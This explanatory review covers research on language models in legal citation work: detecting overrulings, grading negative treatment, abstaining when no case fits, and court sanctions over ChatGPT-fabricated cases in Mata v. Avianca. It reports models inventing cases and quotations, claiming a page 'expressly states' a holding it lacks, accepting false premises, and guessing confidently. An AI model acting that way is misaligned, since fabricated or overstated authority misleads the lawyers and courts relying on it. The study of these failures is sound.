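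The models received the full text of the overruling decision, including any concurrences and dissents. The median length was 17,607 words, and the longest text had 116,455. Each model did three tasks, which can be illustrated with *Hohn v. United States*, a 1998 decision that overruled *House v. Mayo* from 1945:

- **Naming:** Which case or cases did *Hohn* overrule? An answer was correct only if it named all of them.
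- **Confirming:** Did *Hohn* overrule *House*? The model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the right answer was always "true".
- **Rejecting the reverse:** Did *House* overrule *Hohn*? The right answer was always "false", because a court can't overrule a decision that doesn't exist yet. The model could see the year of each case.

Another model, GPT-4o, compared the names in the first task with the answer key. Human experts checked a tenth of its verdicts and agreed with 98 percent of them. These are the shares of correct answers:

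| Model | Naming | Confirming | Rejecting the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Some wrong answers in the naming task left out a case. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled both *Booth v. Maryland* and *South Carolina v. Gathers*, but one response named only *Gathers*. A lawyer about to cite *Booth* would not have learned from that response that it had been overruled. Other answers named a case that the opinion only mentions instead of the one it overruled. *Garland v. Washington* (1914) overruled *Crain v. United States*, but one response gave *Rogers v. Peck*.

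In the third kind of error, the model named a case that doesn't appear in the opinion. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination, a term that has a broader meaning in the Stanford study. Asked about *Garland*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced *Miles v. Graham*, a 1925 case decided eleven years after *Garland*. The paper gives examples of each kind but no counts, so it's unclear which was most common.

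### "False" and "unknown"

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well at naming cases but failed in very different ways at confirming them. GPT-5 answered "true" for 178 pairs, "false" for 55 and "unknown" for 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "true" for 100, "false" for 5 and "unknown" for 131.

If a model answers "unknown", a lawyer has to read the opinion. A mistaken "false" suggests that an overruled case is safe to cite, and GPT-5 gave eleven times as many of those as Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been nearly useless to a lawyer who wanted to avoid looking up 131 cases, but safer for one willing to do that reading.

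The right answer to the confirming question was always "true", so a program that printed "true" every time would have scored 100 percent. The task had no pairs in which the later decision cites the earlier one without overruling it, although most citations are of this kind. The scores therefore don't show how often a model would wrongly report that a precedent was overruled.

### Older and newer opinions

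Zhang and colleagues also split the naming results by the date of the overruling decision:

| Period | Pairs | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 35% | 65% | 18% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 54% | 72% | 25% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 82% | 75% | 39% |

They conclude that all the models were sensitive to the era of the cases, and suggest that the models handled the vocabulary and citation habits of nineteenth-century judges poorly because they were trained on mostly modern text. This explanation is plausible for GPT-5, whose score more than doubled from the first period to the last. The evidence is weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the earliest period had only 17 pairs and the gap between its scores of 65 and 75 percent amounts to about two pairs.

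GPT-5's pattern may also be partly due to memory. Modern overrulings include some of the most discussed decisions in American law, so a model may know from its training which case *Payne* overruled without reading the opinion it was given. Zhang and colleagues report no run without the opinions, so their results don't show how much of the score came from memory. If memory helped, even the figures for modern cases overstate how well the models read.

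### Shortcuts and rival explanations

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models rely on "shallow logical heuristics" instead of understanding the opinions. Their main evidence is the contrast between the second and third tasks. The same models that often failed to confirm a real overruling were nearly perfect at rejecting an impossible one, which they could do by comparing two dates.

Comparing the dates is the right way to do the third task, so one would expect a perfect score from a model whether or not it understood the opinions. The results on this task show that the better models knew an earlier case can't overrule a later one, but not how they approached the second task.

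*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) offers stronger evidence that models take shortcuts. Verma changed only the page number in real citations, so that the new page came from the right case but usually didn't support the point, and asked models whether it did. One of the citations was to *Gross*, the Supreme Court decision that the full Sixth Circuit relied on in *Lewis*. GPT-5 received page 2355 instead of page 2352, accepted the citation and wrote that the text "expressly states" the holding. In about two-thirds of the errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation treated a shared topic as support and claimed support that wasn't on the page.

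This shortcut could explain some of the confusion in the naming task, where a model picked a case that the opinion discusses but doesn't overrule. It can't explain the failures in the confirming task, where the models answered "true" too rarely. An overruling opinion and the case it overrules are about the same question, so a model that went by topic alone would answer "true" too often.

The wording of the question is a more likely explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right cases for 173 pairs but confirmed only 100, so it didn't confirm at least 73 pairs for which it identified the overruled case in the other task. It received the same opinion both times, so difficulty in reading the opinion can't explain the gap, but the change of question and the option of answering "unknown" might.

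Qwen3 named the right cases for only 5 of the 236 pairs, although it was among the top three models on the long-document benchmark the researchers used to choose their models. Here too, a problem with the setup, such as the settings or the required answer format, seems more likely than such a complete failure to read.

Other experiments confirm that small changes to a prompt can have large effects. When GPT-5 was told to check the cited page itself in Verma's test, it caught 68.8 percent of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 55.5 percent, but it also rejected 16.9 percent of sound citations, up from 11.6 percent. Molfetta, Cocchieri and Ragazzi (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, also found legal language models sensitive to superficial formatting. Zhang and colleagues used one wording for each task, so their scores reflect the wording as well as the models.

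Length may matter too, but the paper doesn't compare scores for short and long opinions. The best available comparison is with the Free Law Project's first test for its citator. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes that test, which used 149 overruled decisions from a congressional list, mixed with a larger number that the Court had not overruled. Each model received six sentences before and after each citation instead of the whole opinion, along with a note on whether they came from the majority, a concurrence or a dissent. The prompt defined overruling, gave examples and listed the ways the opinion might refer to the earlier case.

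Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 90 percent recall when given an excerpt and a careful prompt. GPT-5, a newer model, recognized 75 percent of the overrulings from full opinions. The comparison suggests that the excerpt and prompt help a great deal, but it doesn't show how much each contributes, and the models and exact cases also differed. Testing one model on both the excerpt and the full text of each opinion, with the same prompt, would be an easy way to settle the question.

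Limits on how much text a model can take in explain very little. Zhang and colleagues list GPT-5's limit as 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which the longest opinion would probably exceed. But OpenAI's *GPT-5* page gives a total limit of 400,000 tokens, of which output can take up at most 128,000, so even that opinion should have fitted. The average opinion was about 19,000 words, far below either limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro could take in a million tokens but answered "unknown" to more than half the confirming questions.

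Some of GPT-5's 55 "false" answers may be defensible. An earlier edition of the congressional list, GPO's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), notes that an overruling sometimes "must be deduced from the principles of related cases", and that opinions about it can differ. Zhang and colleagues describe a stricter rule for the edition they used. If any deduced overrulings remained in that edition, a model looking for an explicit statement would correctly have found none. A lawyer could check this by reading the 55 opinions.

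The evidence supports the conclusion that, with these prompts, models from mid-2025 were not reliable enough for a lawyer to use to check whether a long opinion had overruled a case. This is narrower than the conclusion Zhang and colleagues draw. The experiment doesn't establish why the models were unreliable.

### Grading the severity of a treatment

Overruling is the clearest kind of negative treatment, and a citator also has to recognize the milder ones. Demir and Canbaz tested this on the 239 pairs of cases that they drew from Hellyer's study of the commercial citators. They used two sets of labels. The detailed set has sixteen kinds of negative treatment, similar to those in Shepard's and KeyCite, plus a neutral label. The simpler set groups them into five categories, ranked by severity:

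| Severity | Category | Examples of detailed labels | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Invalidated | Overruled, overruling recognized, reversed | 30 |
| 4 | Criticized or questioned | Criticized, questioned, called into doubt | 49 |
| 3 | Limited or distinguished | Distinguished, declined to extend, not followed | 156 |
| 2 | Conflict noted | Disagreement recognized | 16 |
| 1 | Neutral | Neutral | 10 |

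"Overruling recognized" means that the later opinion reports an overruling by another decision. The pair counts add up to more than 239 because some pairs have several acceptable labels. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of them.

Four models took the test, once with instructions only and once with three worked examples added. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the five categories, at 79.1 percent, and GPT-5-mini scored highest on the detailed labels, at 67.7 percent. Both scores came from the runs without examples.

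These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have been right for 156 of the 239 pairs, or 65 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat that by 14 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 70 percent without examples, beat it by only 5. On the detailed labels, always answering "distinguished" would have scored at least 55 percent, more than the smaller Qwen3 model in this test scored without examples.

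The worked examples often lowered scores. Qwen3 fell from 69 to 53 percent on the five categories, and GPT-5-mini fell from 68 to 58 percent on the detailed labels. The task and cases were the same in both runs, so these drops are further evidence of how much a result can depend on the prompt.

The paper contradicts itself about how much of each opinion the models read. The section on prompts describes an excerpt with the paragraphs that analyse the earlier case, while the section on limitations describes the full text. If the models read excerpts, they didn't have to find the relevant passage themselves. An excerpt can also leave out what matters, and Demir and Canbaz found some cases in which only a footnote showed which label was right.

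### Nine missed out of thirty

The most important figure for a lawyer is recall for invalidated precedents, which was 70 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model on the five categories. It correctly labeled 21 of the 30 pairs in which the later opinion overruled or reversed the earlier case, or reported that another decision had deprived it of force. It put the other nine in a milder category. A few of the nine may have had a second acceptable label and so may not have counted as mistakes, but none would have produced the equivalent of a red flag. The model also wrongly placed four other pairs in the most severe category.

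With only 30 pairs, the true recall could be anywhere from about 50 to 85 percent. That recall is also measured per pair, while a lawyer needs to know whether a case has been overruled. Most of the 30 later opinions only reported an overruling made elsewhere. A citator checks every opinion that cites a case, so it may find in one opinion an overruling it missed in another. On the day of the overruling, however, only the overruling opinion is available, and it may be harder to classify. On the detailed labels, GPT-5-mini recognized 13 of the 18 opinions that reported an overruling but only 2 of the 6 that overruled a case themselves. The numbers are tiny, but the difference makes sense because a judge who reports an old overruling often uses the set phrases that Bad Law Bot searched for.

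Gemini 2.5 Flash also labelled ten negative treatments as neutral, which would have given a lawyer no warning. It wrongly labelled five of the ten neutral pairs as negative. These pairs were unusually hard, since a commercial citator had already got each of them wrong. But neutral citations are far more common in real opinions than in this sample, so even a much lower rate of false alarms would produce many wrong flags in a citator.

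In one error, the model labelled a later opinion as limiting *Kail v. Heckler*. The court had rejected a claimant's overly broad reading of *Kail* but left the precedent unchanged.

### The Average Severity Error

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong label equally. Suppose a citator had labeled the full Sixth Circuit's 2012 treatment of *Monette* "distinguished". A lawyer would have concluded that the sole-cause rule still stood and that the later dispute had different facts, and might have built a brief on a rule the court had abandoned. Confusing "criticized" with "questioned" does much less harm. With either label, the lawyer would understand that a later judge had doubts about the case but that it still stands, and would read the later opinion next.

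Demir and Canbaz therefore propose a measure called the Average Severity Error. They describe it in words, as the average size of the error on their five-point scale. As a formula, for *N* pairs, that is:

Average Severity Error = (1/N) × Σ |predicted severity − true severity|

Calling an overruled case "distinguished" adds |3 − 5| = 2 to the sum, and calling it neutral adds 4. Confusing "criticized" with "questioned" adds nothing, because both have a severity of 4. A perfect model would score 0. These are the results without worked examples:

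| Model | Accuracy, five categories | Severity error | Accuracy, detailed labels | Severity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1% | 0.39 | 64.6% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.0% | 0.53 | 67.7% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 0.58 | 66.4% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 69.5% | 0.54 | 53.6% | 0.57 |

Some of the rankings depend on whether models are scored by accuracy or by the severity of their mistakes. GPT-5-mini chose the right detailed label most often, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's mistakes were less serious overall. On the five categories, GPT-5-mini was over six points more accurate than Qwen3 but had almost the same severity error, so its mistakes must have been more serious on average.

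The average of 0.39 is small because it includes the correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 50 mistakes on the 239 pairs. If correct answers counted as zero, the mistakes averaged nearly two steps, which is the distance between "overruled" and "distinguished".

Some choices in the scale are debatable. It ranks criticism above limiting, although only limiting reduces a rule's force. It puts "not followed" in the same category as "distinguished". In one pair, a bankruptcy court refused to follow a 1984 decision, *In re Matthews*, because of its "unintended and inequitable results". The model answered "criticized or questioned" and lost a point, though Demir and Canbaz themselves call that answer highly defensible.

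The formula also deducts the same two points whether a model calls a distinguished case overruled or an overruled case distinguished. The first mistake usually leads to some unnecessary reading, while the second can make a lawyer lose an argument in court. A version for practical use should penalize the second more heavily.

### Results on newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of either experiment on models released in 2026. Those models are much stronger than the ones tested, so the percentages above reflect performance in 2025 and can't be applied to current tools.

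A newer benchmark, *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026), doesn't fill the gap. It labels 6,294 everyday claims about Supreme Court law as supported, refuted or overruled. The only general language model tested on the full task was GPT-4o, from 2024, which chose the right label for 60 percent of the test claims from memory and 57 percent with web search. Only 43 of the 500 test claims are in the overruled class. Human reviewers rejected a quarter of the candidates for that class, compared with about a tenth for the others, which shows that reliable examples of overruling are hard to produce automatically.

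The closest work to a test of overruling with newer models is by Swidey, of the company Third Wave Systems, who put legal questions to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and confirmed that 441 of the cases they cited were real. Of these, 30 (6.8 percent) had lost their force or received some other negative treatment. Swidey's checking system uses models from two families to read the later opinions. In a separate trial, its first stage recognized 96.9 percent of 64 Supreme Court decisions known to be overruled. That is far better than the 2025 results, but recall doesn't measure how many sound cases the system would also flag.

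In one test, Verma replaced each correct citation with a case that the correct one had distinguished or criticized, which made the wrong citation look plausible. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 91 percent of the swaps involving distinguished cases and 81 percent of those involving criticized ones, without rejecting any sound citation. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 74 and 68 percent. Each figure rests on fewer than 40 examples. The models only had to judge whether the citation supported the point, so a high score doesn't show that they could identify whether a case had been distinguished or criticized.

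Research in another field offers a better design for testing overruling. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether models detect that an answer cites a technical standard for the internet after a newer one has replaced it. To catch models that flag any old citation, they included two kinds of correct answer. One cited the replaced standard in response to a question about a date before the replacement. The other cited an older standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. In a pilot, one model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date. It would have scored very well on a test like the confirming task, where every pair is a real overruling. A legal version could use cases that a later opinion discusses at length but does not overrule.

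The results also matter for anyone combining a model with a citator. Shah and colleagues first gave the models both documents, after removing any sentence that stated the replacement. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added a line from an incomplete record, which wrongly listed the old standard as still in force, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 1 and GPT-5.5 caught 9.

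A citator that fails to record an overruling also shows the old case as good law. If models treat citators the way they treated this record, giving a model a citator could stop it from noticing an overruling it would have found by reading the opinions. In the same experiment, when a warning said the record was incomplete, both models again caught most of what the record had made them miss, but the warning also brought back false alarms about standards that were still in force.

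## Language models asked for a case when none fits

A lawyer may look for a supporting case that doesn't exist, perhaps because no court has decided the point or only courts in other states have. The useful answer is then that no case fits, and giving that answer instead of naming a case is called abstaining. A system that doesn't abstain tends to offer the closest match it has, as Lexis+ AI did in the Stanford test when asked about the opinions of a judge who never existed.

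### Cases from memory

A model without a database has to answer such requests from memory. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how well this works. They sampled 5,000 published decisions from each level of the federal courts and asked four models from 2023, including GPT-4, more than 800,000 questions. Errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for trial courts. Asked which court had decided a case, GPT-4 was always right about Supreme Court decisions, but wrong about 49 percent of appeals court decisions and 83 percent of trial court decisions.

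Some of that difference arises because the question included the citation. One reporter prints all Supreme Court decisions and nothing else, so a citation to it identifies the court, while a citation to the trial court series could refer to any of 94 courts. Fame also mattered, because among Supreme Court cases, errors became much rarer for those in the top tenth by PageRank.

Dahl and colleagues did not count a refusal to answer as an error. When they asked GPT-4 for any quotation from a given appeals court decision, it was wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. The model is very unlikely to have memorized thousands of obscure opinions, so it probably declined almost every time. When the prompt began with a few worked examples, the error rate rose to 64 percent, apparently because the examples led the model to answer instead of declining.

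The models also accepted false premises. In one task, they were asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it had never overruled. GPT-4 gave a year for 53 percent of 1,000 such decisions, and Google's PaLM 2 gave one for all of them. All four models tested are now obsolete.

### Judging a citation and producing one

Later models still did badly without a database. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, wrote 23,646 questions based on 1,000 American opinions from the past decade and tested 21 models, from very small open ones to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. The study appeared in May 2026. These are the lowest and highest scores, out of 100:

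| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| List the cases that the court cited, given a description of the dispute | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| Complete a partial list of those cases | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Spot and correct a wrong volume, page or reporter | 41 | 76 |
| Name the case from an anonymous account of it | 35 | 74 |
| Confirm that a named case supports a principle, or correct it | 67 | 96 |

The first two scores are F1 scores, and a citation counts only if the volume, reporter and page all match. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can often judge citations they could not have produced.

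The scoring exaggerates this gap. In the last three tasks, another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded each answer from 0 to 5, and a wrong case or a false alarm still earned 2 points, or 40 out of 100. A model that named the wrong case every time would therefore score 40 for naming cases, and 18 of the 21 models scored below 44. In the paper's example of the last task, the first sentence of the question mentions the right case, so a model could correct the wrong one by copying. A tiny DeepSeek model that could list almost no citations outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all three tasks, which suggests that the scores measure something besides knowledge of case law.

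The low scores may understate how well the models did, because the answer key contains only the cases that the court cited. A real and useful case that the court left out counts as wrong. Reviewers examined a sample of the citations that didn't match the key, but the paper doesn't report how many were invented.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that models recognize more than they can recall. Given only a case's citation and five possible holdings, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding for 74 percent of 406 cases, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing.

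Chen and colleagues also examined low-scoring answers to the two listing tasks and the case-naming task. In these answers, 20 of the 21 models named a specific case more than 94 percent of the time instead of expressing uncertainty. The prompt discouraged abstention by telling them to list the relevant cases directly. In a follow-up, the researchers told three small open models not to guess. A Llama model then abstained on 37 percent of the questions, a Qwen model on 30 percent, and a Mistral model on only 2 percent. With or without the instruction, hardly any of the three models' answers were correct, so all three should have abstained nearly every time.

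### A test with the right holding removed

In October 2026 Demir published a more direct test of abstention that uses CaseHOLD, a dataset built from real opinions. (Paxton's citator examples came from a simpler companion task about overruling.) Judges often follow a citation with a short summary in parentheses, such as "holding that" followed by the rule. Each of the 5,314 items in the test set gives the model a passage with this summary removed and five holdings to choose from. One is what the judge wrote, and the other four are similarly worded holdings from other citations.

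Demir added a sixth option to each item: "none of the listed holdings is the one the passage cites the case for." In 1,670 randomly chosen items, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similar one from elsewhere in the dataset, which made "none" the right answer. In the other 3,644 items, the right holding remained, so "none" was wrong. The replacements resembled the missing holdings about as closely as CaseHOLD's original wrong options do, so they should have been no easier to reject.

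One passage cites *In re Bernal*, a Ninth Circuit decision, while discussing whether a court should create a remedy because it looks better in hindsight. All the listed holdings concern remedies. The replacement holding is about whether it matters that a party pursued a remedy late, as opposed to raising the claim late. All six ordinary language models in the test chose it, while three of the four "decision models" chose "none".

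A decision model is built on a language model, but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. For the *Bernal* passage, it might return 55 percent for one holding, 30 percent for "none" and the rest for the other options. These probabilities are meant to be calibrated, so that answers given a probability of 80 percent are right about 80 percent of the time. The company TypeSafe released the first such model, Jev, in September 2026, and Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, already publishes a separate index for decision models.

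In the next table, the wrong-pick rate is how often the model chose a holding when none was correct (1,670 items). The false-abstention rate is how often it answered "none" when one was correct (the other 3,644 items). The accuracy column gives results on the original five-option test.

| Model | Type | Accuracy, original test | Wrong picks | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
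| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Language | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Language | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
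| GPT-4o-mini | Language | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

A model's accuracy on the original test is a poor guide to what it does when the right holding is missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider were equally accurate on the original test, but pplx-decider made 50% more wrong picks when the right holding was missing. Claude Haiku 5.5 was slightly more accurate than GLM 5.3 Flash on the original test but made far more wrong picks. Almost all published tests of legal AI measure only accuracy when a right answer is available.

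Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also rejected the right holding in a quarter of the items that had one. A model can make fewer wrong picks by answering "none" more often, without getting better at telling the two kinds of item apart. To measure that ability, Demir calculated how often a decision model gives a higher probability of "none" to a random item without a right holding than to a random item with one. The figure is 89 percent for pplx-decider and 78 percent for Jev, so pplx-decider was better at detecting a missing holding, although it chose a holding more readily in its final answers.

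A user can change how boldly a decision model answers by choosing how high the probability of "none" must be before it abstains. When pplx-decider is set to match Gemini's false abstention rate of 4.2 percent, it recognizes 58 percent of the missing holdings, compared with 62 percent for Gemini. Gemini beat all four decision models at that rate, but they are adjustable and cheap. A thousand questions cost 1.2 cents with pplx-decider and 66 cents with Gemini. The difference is too small to matter to a lawyer checking one brief, but it adds up for a publisher checking millions of citations.

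### Wrong citations against extra reviews

The low price makes it practical to check every answer with a decision model. Demir tested a rule that accepts Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gives the same one, and sends every other item to a person. The figures below are shares of 3,720 items, with and without a right holding. An "unnecessary review" is an item sent to a person although the right holding was present.

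| Outcome | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary review | 3.0% | 12.7% |

The second opinion halves the wrong citations and quadruples the unnecessary reviews. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a review. If a wrong citation costs *k* times as much as an unnecessary review, the total cost per 100 items is:

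Cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

For Gemini alone this gives 18.4k + 3.0, and for the pair 9.4k + 12.7. The pair is cheaper when:

18.4k + 3.0 > 9.4k + 12.7

9.0k > 9.7

k > 1.08

The second opinion is therefore worth having once a wrong citation costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a review. If the two cost the same, Gemini alone is very slightly better, with a cost of 21.4 against 22.1 for the pair. If a wrong citation costs five times as much as a review, the pair is much better, at 59.7 against 95.0 for Gemini alone.

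Demir knows of no study that measures *k* for legal research. Its value probably depends mostly on what the lawyer does next. If the lawyer reads every cited case before relying on it, a wrong citation wastes little more than the time it takes to open the case and reject it, so *k* is close to 1 and the second opinion hardly matters. If the lawyer copies the citation into a brief without reading the case, *k* could be in the hundreds, and the second opinion is most valuable.

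Any rule that sends more answers to a person will catch some errors, so a fair comparison for the second opinion is reviewing Gemini's picks at random. Based on the published rates, random review would lead to more than three unnecessary reviews for each wrong citation it caught. Reviewing the picks on which the two models disagree leads to about one, so disagreement helps identify wrong citations.

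The 12.7 percent figure understates the workload because it leaves out the flagged items that really had no right holding. A lawyer can't tell in advance which flags are correct and has to check them all. Based on the published rates, total flags would rise from a little over a fifth of all items to more than a third. At *k* = 10, the best arrangement for most pairs of models lowers wrong citations to about 2 percent or less but sends more than half of the items to review, which may leave the tool with little practical use.

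### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way developers train and grade models encourages guessing. The argument has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns patterns from a large amount of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if it has seen them often enough. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect a model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage. Case citations are much like birthdays. A model might estimate the volume from the year of *Monette*, but no detail about a nurse, a wheelchair or the ADA would help it work out that the case starts on page 1173.

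The second stage of training is supposed to reduce such errors, but developers judge the results with tests that mostly award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A search engine helps a model find answers, but when the search fails, the same grading still rewards a guess.

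They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can then expect this score if it answers:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The result is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake loses 9 points.

The same reasoning applies to legal research. If an abstention leads to one lookup and a wrong citation leads to *k* lookups, a system should name a case only when the chance that it is right exceeds 1 − 1/k. At *k* = 10, that threshold is 90 percent. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading assumes *k* = 1, where any chance of being right is enough to justify naming a case.

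One of Demir's side experiments supports the idea that training can teach a model to abstain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at first answered "none" for 58 percent of the items that had a right holding. After training on 10,000 examples with answers, including some where "none" was right, it picked a wrong holding for 38.1 percent of the items without a right one and wrongly answered "none" for 7.2 percent of the others. Those rates are close to those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much stronger model in general. The training took about 90 minutes on a single workstation graphics card, so a law firm that can't send client documents to an outside company could run such a model itself.

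A pilot by Demir with 1,000 items fits the argument less well. Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence along with each answer. The model picked a holding in 60 percent of the items that had no right one, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91 percent. We would expect lower confidence if the model had been guessing despite doubts. It seems more often to have mistaken the wrong holding for the right one. Discarding answers with a stated confidence below 90 percent removed many of the wrong picks, but a user can find a suitable cutoff only by testing the model on examples with known answers.

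Leading models vary widely in how often they guess, so developers' choices make a large difference. Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 factual questions on many topics, which models answer without search or other tools. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the rate at 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The following month, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put it at 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

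GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, yet it still guessed often. Newer models don't necessarily guess less. Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra both guessed at higher rates than their predecessors, and Demir notes that fabricated legal citations have not declined consistently across ChatGPT versions.

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly. Of the rest, it answered 11 percent wrongly, or about 5 percent of all questions, and declined the others, about 37 percent of the total. A lawyer would get an answer from it less often than from a model that guesses more, but could trust the answer more. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's overall index now includes a separate component for avoiding wrong guesses, though this component counts for half as much as accuracy on the same questions.

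### Other models and other kinds of absence

Demir's figures are for small or cheap models at low reasoning settings. Models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, with time to reason, would probably notice more often when a holding was missing, but Demir cites an earlier study in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. The tested models also couldn't search, so they had to judge *In re Bernal* from a short excerpt of the opinion that cited it. A research tool could have opened the case and read what the Ninth Circuit decided.

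The rates of wrong citations also depend on how many items lack a right answer. Demir removed the right holding from 31 percent of the items, and those items produced nearly two-thirds of Gemini's wrong citations. Nobody knows how often lawyers ask for a case that doesn't exist. Lawyers whose questions usually have an answer would see fewer wrong citations than Demir found, and those with unusual cases might see more.

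Authority can also be absent in ways other than a missing holding. As Demir points out, a case may have been overruled, come from the wrong jurisdiction or not exist at all. For example, an opinion from before 2012 might cite *Monette* for the sole-cause rule. In this test, the right answer for that passage would be the sole-cause holding, because that is what the judge wrote, but a lawyer with an ADA case today would need the system to answer "none".

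## Citation errors in court filings and the lawyer's duty to check

A wrong case from a research tool does little harm if a lawyer opens and rejects it. Since 2023, courts in many countries have written about filings in which nobody did so. Their orders often record the tool, the person who noticed the error and its consequences. They also show how lawyers respond when told that a citation is false, which no benchmark measures.

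### Cases that never existed

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca answered that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. According to Charlotin's online database *AI Hallucination Cases*, Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, normally worked in state courts and had trouble finding federal cases through a limited research subscription. Schwartz asked ChatGPT instead. On 1 March 2023 a colleague signed and filed the resulting document without reading any of the cases it cited.

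Avianca's lawyers caught the problem within two weeks. They told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the points they were cited for. The judge could not find several of the cases either and ordered copies. The firm that had cited them then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written.

The sanctions decision, *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023), examines one of these excerpts in detail, from the nonexistent *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The excerpt carried the names of three real judges and a docket number from an unrelated case. Its reporter reference, 925 F.3d 1339, falls inside a decision by a different court. The opinion begins with Susan Varghese's claim over a man's death but soon turns to Anish Varghese, who could not board an overbooked flight. It also relies on other cases that don't exist.

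Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished, but its citation was to F.3d, a printed reporter, so he should have concluded that the case didn't exist. Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named on a fake opinion. He blamed them in large part for standing by the cases for more than two months after Avianca's warning.

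Fake citations can spread even among people who know they are fake. The lawyers who defended Schwartz's firm listed three of the invented cases in their own brief's table of authorities, then noticed and corrected the mistake.

### An outline that passed between two firms

*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in the Central District of California (2025), involved large firms and professional tools. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge appointed to manage part of the case, asked both sides for short briefs on whether the insurer could keep certain documents secret. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI to help prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who built the plaintiff's brief from it without knowing that AI had been used. Nobody at either firm checked the citations.

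The ABA Journal quotes the lawyer's sworn statement, which names CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. The first two are Thomson Reuters products sold to lawyers. Access to a legal database did not prevent the errors. Wilner's order does not link particular errors to particular tools, so the case doesn't show that CoCounsel or Westlaw produced any of them.

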